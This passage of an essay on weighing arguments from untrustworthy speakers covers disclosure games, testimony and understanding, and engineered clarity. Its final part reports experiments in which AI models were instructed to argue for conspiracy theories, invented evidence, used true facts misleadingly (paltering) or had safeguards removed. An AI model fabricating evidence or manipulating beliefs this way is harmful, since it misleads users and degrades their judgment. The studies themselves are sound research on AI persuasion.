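Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium, a situation in which neither party could do better by behaving differently and the buyer always takes what she hears into account. The salesman could always tell the whole truth, so whatever he says instead must leave the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as the truth would. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so if her estimate is never too low, it can never be too high either.

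Vagueness doesn't help the seller. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom notes, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, extended the analysis to several interested parties and found that competition between them may be unnecessary if the listener is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the speakers' preferences. If she lacks that sophistication or information, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove her need for them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

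These results support the reply about considerations, since they describe a listener who learns the truth from a speaker she has good reason to suspect. She can do this even if he isn't candid, but she has to know what he could have shown her so that she notices when he withholds it.

### How much the listener thinks the speaker knows

Milgrom says that his model takes verification to an extreme. In effect, the buyer can check both the facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that a more realistic model might leave the buyer unsure how many facts the salesman has.

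Later economists built such models. Suppose that only half of the dealers have an inspection report, and the others have nothing to show. A buyer who sees no report can't tell whether the dealer is hiding a bad grade or has none. If dealers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the average grade of a car without a report is:

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6

A dealer whose report shows a 2 does better by withholding it, since buyers may think he has no report. A dealer with a 3 still prefers to show his, so unraveling stops there. If 90% of dealers have reports, only those with a 1 withhold them, and a car offered without a report is worth about 1.7 on average. Buyers should be more suspicious of silence when they think the seller is better informed.

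Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves this for much more complicated kinds of evidence. A prosecutor can hide a DNA match but can't fake one. A juror who expects more evidence thinks it relatively more likely that a prosecutor could be holding something back. Rappoport shows that such a listener responds less favourably to everything the speaker presents, whatever her own preferences are. He links this to the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic science, and cites a 2009 finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

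The same rule applies to a far more capable arguer, who presumably knows more and has more to choose from. In Gwern's example, four good arguments lose their value when the speaker has ten. The rule is sometimes unfair to the speaker. If an honest prosecutor has only two witnesses, a juror who believes he must have had more will discount his case.

Real listeners may not be suspicious enough. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments senders frequently withheld unfavourable information and receivers stayed too optimistic about what they had not seen. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) describes many cases of incomplete unraveling, which researchers have blamed on senders not thinking enough steps ahead. That is plausible, since even the five-grade example takes several steps. But *Strategic Reasoning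 in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) reports behaviour consistent with fairly high levels of reasoning.

### Considerations the listener cannot imagine

The suspicious buyer knows that inspection reports exist, so she notices that the dealer hasn't shown her one. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, ask what happens when a good has a feature that the buyer has never thought of. A buyer who is uncertain whether a flat is damp can ask, and can draw her own conclusion if the agent changes the subject. But if she has never heard of a lease under which the ground rent doubles every ten years, she won't notice that the agent hasn't mentioned it.

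In their model, a seller mentions the feature only if doing so benefits him. A buyer who hears nothing still reasons correctly about the features she knows of, so the seller's information about those comes out. But she implicitly assumes that the feature she hasn't thought of has its ordinary value, and she overpays if it doesn't. Full disclosure can therefore fail even when the seller says nothing false and the buyer is rational.

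Li and Schipper tested this in the laboratory. Their design, which Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, set out in an early draft, used a product whose quality was either 2 or 3. It could also have a special feature, which was useful only if the quality was 3. A buyer could purchase one to four units at $4 each, and the best number to buy was as follows:

| Product | Best purchase if the buyer knows everything | Purchase if she has never heard of the feature |
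|---|---|---|
| Quality 2, special feature | 1 | 2 |
| Quality 2, no feature | 2 | 2 |
| Quality 3, no feature | 3 | 3 |
| Quality 3, special feature | 4 | 3 |

If the quality is 2 and the product has the feature, revealing the feature lowers the seller's earnings from $8 to $4 but raises the buyer's payoff from 8 to 14. If the quality is 3, revealing it raises the seller's earnings from $12 to $16 and the buyer's payoff from 14 to 20. An interested party can therefore help a listener by bringing up something that had never occurred to her, but he won't do it when it would cost him a sale.

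Participants played 15 rounds with quality alone. In the sixteenth round, the researchers told either both players about the feature or only the seller. In the 2017 draft, full disclosure was less common when only the seller knew, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only marginally significant. Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, again found a pattern consistent with the prediction, but a closer look suggested that it arose because some sellers naively told buyers about the feature and the buyers became confused. So the experiment is weak evidence that people exploit others' ignorance as the theory describes. It does suggest that listeners may be unable to use a new consideration well just after somebody has raised it, which makes it harder to reply that listeners can weigh considerations for themselves.

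A listener may know that there are things she hasn't thought of without being able to name them. This should make her cautious, but she can't tell how cautious to be. The coin calculations assumed that you knew there were ten flips. Suppose the speaker names three heads whenever he can, and you don't know how many flips he has seen. If he saw three, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If he saw five, it is 79%; if ten, 59%; and if twenty, barely more than 50%. An arguer with an enormous stock of facts, such as a chatbot that persuades through the quantity of information it supplies, may be closer to the speaker who saw twenty flips than to the one who saw three. If you can't estimate how many flips the speaker saw, you can't calculate how much weight to give the three heads.

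A second speaker with opposite interests would help more here than further suspicion, because he has a motive to mention the lease that the agent left out. But his interests must really be opposed to the agent's. Two agents selling flats in the same building will both keep quiet about the ground rent, so a buyer who plays them off against each other won't learn about it from either.

The listener could also ask a question that requires no imagination: "Do you know of anything that would change my mind?" If he does, an advocate who says only true things would have to admit it or refuse to answer, and she could treat a refusal as she would a missing inspection report. But she has to be sure that he won't lie, and she can't check what he knows the way she can check the blue stamp by looking at the box.

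## Understanding gained from a source one does not trust

A tutor has forged his degree and bills his pupil for lessons he never gave. He also teaches her to solve equations such as *x*² + 6*x* = 16. He draws a square with sides of length *x* and adds a strip 3 wide along two neighbouring sides, so the area is *x*² + 6*x*, which is 16. The shape is a larger square with a 3-by-3 corner missing. Filling in the corner adds 9, which makes the area 25 and each side 5. Each side is also *x* + 3, so *x* is 2. The pupil can check this by putting 2 back into the equation.

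After the tutor's arrest, his student can still solve *x*² + 10*x* = 39 by adding 25 to both sides, and she can show a friend why she adds 25. According to the reply about understanding, many arguments work like this lesson. Besides making a conclusion more or less probable, they can leave the listener able to explain a subject, extend the explanation to cases the speaker never mentioned, and apply it to her own problems. If the speaker proved to be a liar, she would lose her reason for believing anything she had accepted only on his word, but she would keep these abilities. It may therefore be worth listening to someone whose word is no evidence at all, whatever effect his argument has on the probability of its conclusion.

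But someone who adopts a conspiracy theory also finds that she can explain things to her friends and apply the theory to each day's news, and she too would say that she now understands. The reply needs some way to tell her apart from the pupil.

### Can a speaker pass on understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can transmit understanding as it transmits knowledge. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who think it can optimists and those who think it can't pessimists. Federica Malfatti, in *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), describes pessimism as the standard view and quotes two defenders. Linda Zagzebski writes that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), writes that testimony can justify a belief but is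 not usually a good way to acquire understanding. Hills thinks that understanding consists of abilities, and Malfatti uses swimming to illustrate why abilities are hard to acquire through testimony. You may believe everything your instructor says about backstroke, but you won't learn it until you get into the pool.

Hills is mainly concerned with morality. Suppose a friend with good judgement tells you that eating meat is wrong. You may come to know that it is wrong by trusting her, but you couldn't say why, or whether the same goes for oysters. Hills thinks this is a serious lack because a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*). According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, she also argues that deferring to others about right and wrong is incompatible with morally worthy action. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills discusses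 a further worry, that making a habit of deferring may damage a person's character.

The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields knowledge at best, but denies that we would understand morality any better by disregarding reliable testimony about it. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. It objects that Hills's account, based on the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions, leaves out the importance of first-hand experience.

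Malfatti reports Kenneth Boyd's argument that, in easy cases, a listener can gain understanding just by believing what a speaker says. Suppose a firefighter tells an electrician that faulty wiring burned a house down. She already knows how wiring starts fires, so she understands why the house burned as soon as she believes him. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a five-year-old hears the same sentence and believes it but doesn't understand why the house burned. Malfatti thinks the simplest explanation is that the child doesn't know what the sentence means. In her view, understanding a fact means fitting it in with everything else you believe. You have to be able to see why it was to be expected, remove any contradictions, and connect it to related facts. A speaker can help with this, but how much work remains depends on what the listener already believes.

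The pessimists' view suits the reply better than the optimists' does. If the listener gains understanding by her own mental work, she keeps it even after discovering that the speaker is dishonest. The understanding the electrician gets from the firefighter is less secure. If she learns that the landlord bribed the firefighter to blame the wiring, she no longer understands why this house burned, although she still understands how bad wiring starts fires.

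### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Malfatti, in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), supports the optimists with the example of an invented science teacher, Lilith, whose principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change. Lilith privately thinks global warming is natural and will reverse itself, but she considers it her duty to present the scientific consensus. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research, and teaches their content well.

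Malfatti lists six things that understanding a theory requires:

1. knowing which propositions belong to it
2. knowing how they depend on one another
3. drawing the right inferences from them
4. using them to make predictions
5. knowing what the world would be like if the theory were true
6. knowing which mechanisms, according to the theory, produce what we observe

None of the six conditions requires believing the theory, so historians can understand Ptolemy's astronomy without believing it. Lilith meets all six. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point at a glacier and say roughly when, according to the theory, it will be gone. But Malfatti denies that she understands climate change itself, because she rejects the best account of it. Lilith's students think she is sincere, so they believe the theory as well as understand it. They therefore come to understand climate change itself,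 even though their teacher does not.

Malfatti also imagines that Lilith's sister is studying a plague of rats in southern India. Lilith works out that, according to the theory, rapid warming there could have killed the cats that used to eat the rats. If she is right and tells her students, they become the first people to understand the plague.

This example shows that understanding doesn't require a sincere speaker, but Lilith's students don't suspect her. If they found out what she really thinks, they could still do all six things on the list, but they could no longer rely on her word that the theory is true and would need that assurance from the IPCC or other scientists. If she had taught them an ingenious false theory that attributed global warming to the sun, they could have learned to do the same six things with it. The reply is right that the abilities belong to the listener, but whether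 they amount to understanding the world depends on whether the theory is true, and the listener may have taken that on trust.

Philosophers disagree about how accurate an explanation must be to provide understanding. Catherine Elgin points out that physicists learn a great deal about gases from a model in which molecules have no size and never attract one another, although no such gas exists. But few would say that a theory helps anyone understand a warming if it wrongly attributes that warming to the sun. The pupil with the quadratic equations avoids this problem because she can see in the diagram why the method works and can check every answer by substitution.

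### How someone can produce the feeling of understanding

C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), uses "clarity" for the feeling that goes with understanding, whether or not the understanding is there. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has time to investigate everything that matters to her, so she needs a rough way of deciding when she has thought enough about something.
2. People often use the feeling of clarity for this. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop when things seem clear.
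3. The feeling can occur without understanding. A sign that never misled anyone would take as long to obtain as a thorough investigation, and so would be useless for saving time.
4. Anyone who can produce the feeling in other people can therefore get them to stop before they find out what is wrong with his account.

The second step is an empirical claim, which Nguyen presents as a plausible hypothesis that needs more research. He supports it with psychological studies in which people more readily accepted statements that were familiar or printed in a legible font. Such statements are easier to take in, and ease is often a reasonable sign of accuracy because people find it easy to think about subjects they know well.

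A pleasing font would lead few people to end an important investigation. Nguyen thinks a manipulator can do better by imitating everything that understanding feels like. This includes the moment when scattered facts fall into place, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared to an orgasm, and the later pleasure of making connections quickly and explaining them to others. A manipulator can produce these feelings with a few simple categories that apply to everything and a story that connects those categories.

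A source who doesn't care whether his account is true has two advantages over an honest teacher. His account has to hold up only until the listener stops examining it, and he can change any part that feels awkward. Nguyen compares this to his mother's view that fast food could always taste better than her cooking because its sellers didn't have to make it nutritious.

The calculation for convincing arguments also applies to clear explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the explanations you meet are true, and that 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel clear. An explanation that feels clear is then 67% likely to be true. If manipulators design the false ones so that 90% of them feel clear, the figure falls to 40%. That is below the 50% for all explanations, so clarity becomes a warning sign. False explanations can be clearer because they can leave out awkward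 facts that true ones have to include.

### Echo chambers and performance scores

Nguyen's first case study is the echo chamber, by which he means a community that teaches its members to distrust outsiders. He draws on Kathleen Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. In their account, Limbaugh described a life-or-death struggle between his side and its enemies, with no reasonable people in between. Listeners who accepted this no longer had to wonder why apparently sincere people disagreed with them about morality, because they could assume those people belonged to the enemy or were under its influence. Nguyen finds the same satisfaction among people who think the Earth is flat, one of whom told CNN that life and the universe had become "more manageable".

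The story also prepares listeners for criticism. If Limbaugh predicts that the liberal media will accuse him of falsifying information, their accusation fulfils his prediction, and his followers may trust him more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption. Nguyen adds that followers can explain the accusation away so easily that they get another feeling of clarity, which gives them another reason to stop thinking.

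The fulfilled prediction gives a listener little reason to trust the broadcaster, though, because a dishonest broadcaster would also expect people to accuse him of falsifying information. If, say, critics would accuse an honest broadcaster 80% of the time and a dishonest one 95% of the time, an accusation should lower her trust slightly, whether or not he predicted it. But to see this, she has to consider what would happen if he were dishonest, and she may not have done so.

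The other case study involves no deceiver. A university where Nguyen once worked required every department to show in numbers how well it taught. Students' marks on multiple-choice tests went into a database as evidence for official learning outcomes such as "Critical Thinking". Those results counted towards the department's outcomes, and then towards the university's "Core Values". Nguyen could see how each number affected the next, justify his courses in terms that administrators would accept, and usually predict what they would do. He had learned to explain, extend and apply the reporting system. This didn't tell him whether his students had become better thinkers, and the system made it easy not to ask. He adds that people who use its official vocabulary will seem more expert than those who try to describe what the numbers miss.

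Nguyen accepts that large organisations need such systems, and that some conspiracy theories are true. He thinks the ease people feel in using a system is genuine understanding only if their thinking tracks something real and handles it well. His own ease with the database felt the same whether or not the scores reflected good teaching, so a person can't tell whether she really understands something from how clear it seems to her.

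### Why no rule of thumb is safe

Nguyen suggests becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as many people already are of snacks that are too delicious. But his 2022 lecture *Hostile Epistemology* explains why this can't be a lasting solution. A rule of thumb saves effort by relying on a sign instead of the thing itself, and somebody can always fake the sign. When buying alcohol, Nguyen avoids bottles with attractive labels, because many new drinks companies employ better designers than distillers. The rule works fairly well, though for years it kept him from a very good local rye whose distiller had an artist sibling. If enough buyers adopt it, companies will design plain labels.

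The same thing happens with ideas. Nguyen grew suspicious of slick, well-produced talks, and then the internet filled with videos of somebody in a basement speaking plainly into a webcam. He now distrusts those too, and expects manipulators to exploit whatever rule he adopts next. He thinks this will continue because people with limited time need shortcuts. He doesn't think people who fall for a faked sign are necessarily lazy or gullible, since they may have used a sensible rule that somebody had learned to exploit.

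Following the philosopher William Wimsatt, Nguyen thinks the best that limited people can do is learn from their mistakes. A manipulator therefore has to hide the mistakes, for example by persuading his followers that anyone who might point them out is corrupt. This is hard in a subject like bridge-building, where everybody can see the bridges fall down if a theory is wrong. It is easier in morality, or in a science that laypeople can't check.

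### Tests that do not depend on the speaker

A listener can start testing her understanding by trying to predict something the speaker hasn't told her. Psychologists tested participants this way by giving them a new puzzle with the same structure after a distrusted explanation. A pupil can try an equation that isn't in her notes and check the answer. Someone who thinks a conspiracy theory helps her understand the news can write down what she expects newspapers to report next month, and what she expects them not to. The theory predicts neither hostile coverage nor silence if both would fit it equally well.

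A false theory can still make correct predictions. Malfatti imagines a beginner in astronomy who is puzzled that some planets occasionally seem to move backwards. Someone tells her that they travel around the Earth on small circles mounted on larger ones. The theory fits what she has seen, and she correctly predicts the backward movement. Astronomers used such circles for centuries to predict where planets would be, but the planets don't move that way. People can also succeed at something because it is easy, not because they understand it. Most drivers can change gear, even if they have mistaken ideas about what happens in the gearbox. And if the theory is about why something happened in the past, such as the execution of Louis XVI, there may be nothing left to predict.

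The listener can also look for objections the speaker never raised and try to answer them. The pupil might wonder what happens with *x*² − 6*x* = 16, where there seem to be no strips to add. If she understands the diagram, she can cut strips off the square instead and find that *x* is 8, but if she has only memorised the steps, she will get stuck. A conspiracy theorist rarely gets stuck, but she often answers every objection by saying that the objector is part of the conspiracy. She can say this whether the objection is good or bad, so it doesn't show that she understands the objection.

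A harder test is to state the best case for the opposing view so well that someone who holds it would recognise it as her own. A follower of Limbaugh who can describe opponents only as wicked or deceived will fail. But Lilith would pass easily, since she teaches the view she rejects, and she is still wrong about the climate. Passing shows that you understand the view you reject, not that you are right to reject it. The listener also needs someone who really holds the opposing view to judge her answer, because if she learned the case for it from the speaker, he may have taught her a weak version, and she can't tell that from the version alone.

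Malfatti proposes asking others more generally. The beginner in her example could discover the mistake by asking astronomers, and Malfatti thinks laypeople should treat disagreement with experts as a sign that they are very probably wrong. When a referee objected that this would have counted against Galileo, she replied that he was himself an expert disagreeing with his equals. Under her test, the listener no longer has to depend on the speaker, but she has to depend on other people's testimony instead. She must then decide whose testimony to accept, and Nguyen doubts that anyone can do this reliably, because laypeople recognise experts by signs that can be faked, such as titles and confident explanations.

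All these tests can miss a slanted framework. Suppose another tutor teaches personal finance and secretly takes commission from a fund manager. He teaches his pupil to compare funds by their average yearly growth, before fees, over ten years. She can rank funds he has never mentioned and explain why one good year proves little. By this method, a fund that grows 8% a year and charges 2% beats one that grows 7% and charges 0.2%. But after 30 years, £10,000 becomes about £57,000 in the first fund and about £72,000 in the second. Her predictions about which fund will grow faster before fees may all come true. She will find the mistake only if she predicts something his method doesn't measure, such as how much money she will have.

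Moral claims can't be checked against a record, as a claim about a bank balance can. Suppose an adviser with a grudge against his dependants convinces someone that we have duties only to people who can return a favour. She can explain the principle, apply it to strangers, and work out what it implies about animals and future generations, so she has the abilities that Hills describes. She will keep them if she learns about the grudge, though she may have understood nothing about right and wrong. Her best test is to apply the principle to a case about which she already has a firm opinion. If it implies that nobody would wrong an abandoned baby by leaving it to die, she can reject it without knowing anything about the adviser. But she can't do this if he has already talked her out of that opinion.

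## Chatbots that argue people out of beliefs and into them

In a recent experiment, one American began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Researchers had instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to argue that the theory was true. It invented several pieces of evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% confident. In a second conversation the same model rebutted its own false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

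Experiments like this one give rough estimates of how often a skilled arguer succeeds with falsehoods compared with truths, and of how much listeners care who is speaking. The calculations so far have used invented values for both.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a chatbot could substantially and durably weaken conspiracy beliefs by answering each believer's own reasons with facts. Psychologists have often described such beliefs as almost immune to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 955 people. In it, 506 people named a conspiracy theory they believed, and the rest named some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against each person's belief for two rounds. Confidence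 in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5.

These results suggest that even committed believers respond to reasons. But the chatbot always argued for the side with better evidence, so the results don't show how persuasive it would have been on the other side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the current version of a preprint first titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

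The table shows the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale, and the share of claims the fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
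| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for the theories and against them. The three newer models, also allowed to invent evidence, differed from one another, but on average they moved people 20.1 points towards the theories and 20.3 points away from them. Measured by the size of the shift, the likelihood ratio is about 1 for both GPT-4o and the newer models. The newer models were more persuasive than GPT-4o, but being persuaded by them was no better a guide to the truth.

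Readers of the Linda puzzle accepted sound arguments far more often than unsound ones, but they could check the reasoning in their heads. Someone talking to a chatbot about chemtrails can't tell on the spot whether a laboratory really found metal in the rainwater, and a model permitted to lie can invent the finding.

Large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth, though the averages don't show this. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, but only 7% moved that far when it argued for it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If a chatbot was equally likely to take either side and has just moved you by at least 40 points, the probability that it was on the right side is therefore about 70%. A small shift is slight evidence that it was on the wrong side, because arguments for the theories produced more small shifts. The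 researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

Participants couldn't have identified the misleading conversations by how they felt. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). They also said they learned more new information from the conversations supporting the theories, and they found the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. Part of the reason may be that they already half believed the theories, so they welcomed arguments for them.

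After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, arguments *against* the theories kept their effect after a correction. The truth therefore held up better than falsehood once somebody had checked the claims. But the researchers' admission that the first chatbot had misled people may have reduced belief as much as the rebuttal did, and nobody is obliged to make such an admission outside a laboratory.

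People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model had argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that spreading something false will hurt their reputation. If so, many of the people whom the model had persuaded privately did not trust their new belief enough to share it publicly.

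### True claims for false conclusions

When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people with accurate claims only, its effect in favour of the theories fell by about two-thirds, while its effect against them hardly changed (third row of the table). This is some evidence that true considerations favour true conclusions.

The model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it started giving accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which explains part of the drop. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

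The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model picked suggestive facts and left out their context, just as the hired advocate picked signs in favour of box B. A fact-checker checking each line of the conversation would find little to correct.

Making false claims doesn't seem to have helped much either. Gemini 3 Pro's claims for the theories were 89% false and raised belief by 16 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's were 41% false and raised it by 23. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that more false claims make a chatbot more persuasive.

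A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to argue for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and it argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief fell by 14.0 points in the group that was supposed to hear the case for the theories. Suppose that such a model always agrees to argue for a true conclusion, and agrees to argue for a false one 21% of the time. The fact that it argues for a claim then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to 82%. This evidence comes entirely from which side the model takes, so a listener who relies on it is trusting the model's word, as in the fourth step of the reduction claim. She also has to know which model she is talking to and that nobody has removed its safeguards.

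### A verdict with reasons and without them

One experiment made nearly the same comparison as the reduction claim, between a speaker's argument and its unsupported assertion. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans each saw 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated how true each one was from 1 to 5, received a verdict from an AI, and could then revise their rating. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". Others also saw a reason that the researchers had generated with GPT-3, a much older and weaker model than those in the table. About half the verdicts were wrong.

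When a deceptive AI gave only a wrong verdict, participants' belief in false headlines rose by 0.71 points and their belief in true ones fell by 1.72. When it also gave an argument, belief in the false headlines rose by another 0.32 and belief in the true ones fell by another 0.72. The arguments increased the verdict's effect by more than 40%, though every one of them supported a wrong answer.

Participants did notice some bad reasoning. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. One false headline said that the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. The AI said this was true because the organisation would be launching a bus tour to publicise a campaign with a different name. Even if there was such a tour, it wouldn't show that anybody had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.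 Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the verdict didn't follow from the explanation. So participants could sometimes catch a faulty step, which they had in front of them, but they had no similar way to catch a false premise.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and surprising. Another possibility is that many people had already judged the headlines roughly correctly, so honest explanations had less to change. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and there is some reason to doubt how carefully they checked their materials. One of their example trivia items is that the black box in a plane is black. They count this as true and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive,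 although that explanation is correct.

People who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were no less likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation of it, and if anything were slightly more likely. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by its wrong verdicts, and the researchers found no sign that giving reasons weakened the effect of trust.

### Against expert human persuaders

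The four experiments in Clark's newsletter come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers preregistered all four, which comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a non-political chat.

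| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuaders in the last three groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue for best, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still did better. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI's.

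For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but chance could explain the improvement, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

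In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

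### Quantity and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it could supply in the time available. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of it. The drop was about twice as large for how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned as for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was.

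This evidence isn't conclusive, because limiting length and speed changes more than the number of claims. The researchers also can't say why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

These findings partly support the reply that arguments give listeners considerations to weigh. The participants didn't know what they were talking to, so the AI can't have persuaded them through its reputation. They changed their views more when they were given more claims, as people would if they were weighing reasons. But a speaker can make many claims that are false or that leave out the other side. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Whether people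 felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

The length of a list of facts no longer separates good cases from bad ones, because a chatbot can produce 37 relevant points for either side of almost any question. It may once have been sensible to be impressed by a long list. A person who can produce a dozen relevant points in fifteen minutes usually knows the subject, and it is hard to find that many for a hopeless position at short notice.

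*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier project by several of the same researchers on what makes a chatbot persuasive and how this affects its accuracy. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Some told the model to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction just to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the listener added less than half a point.

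A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen replies would persuade someone most, and had the chatbot send that one. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

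The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Since false claims worked about as well as true ones, how far a person moved was a better measure of how much the chatbot had said than of how much of it was right.

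### Labels and warnings

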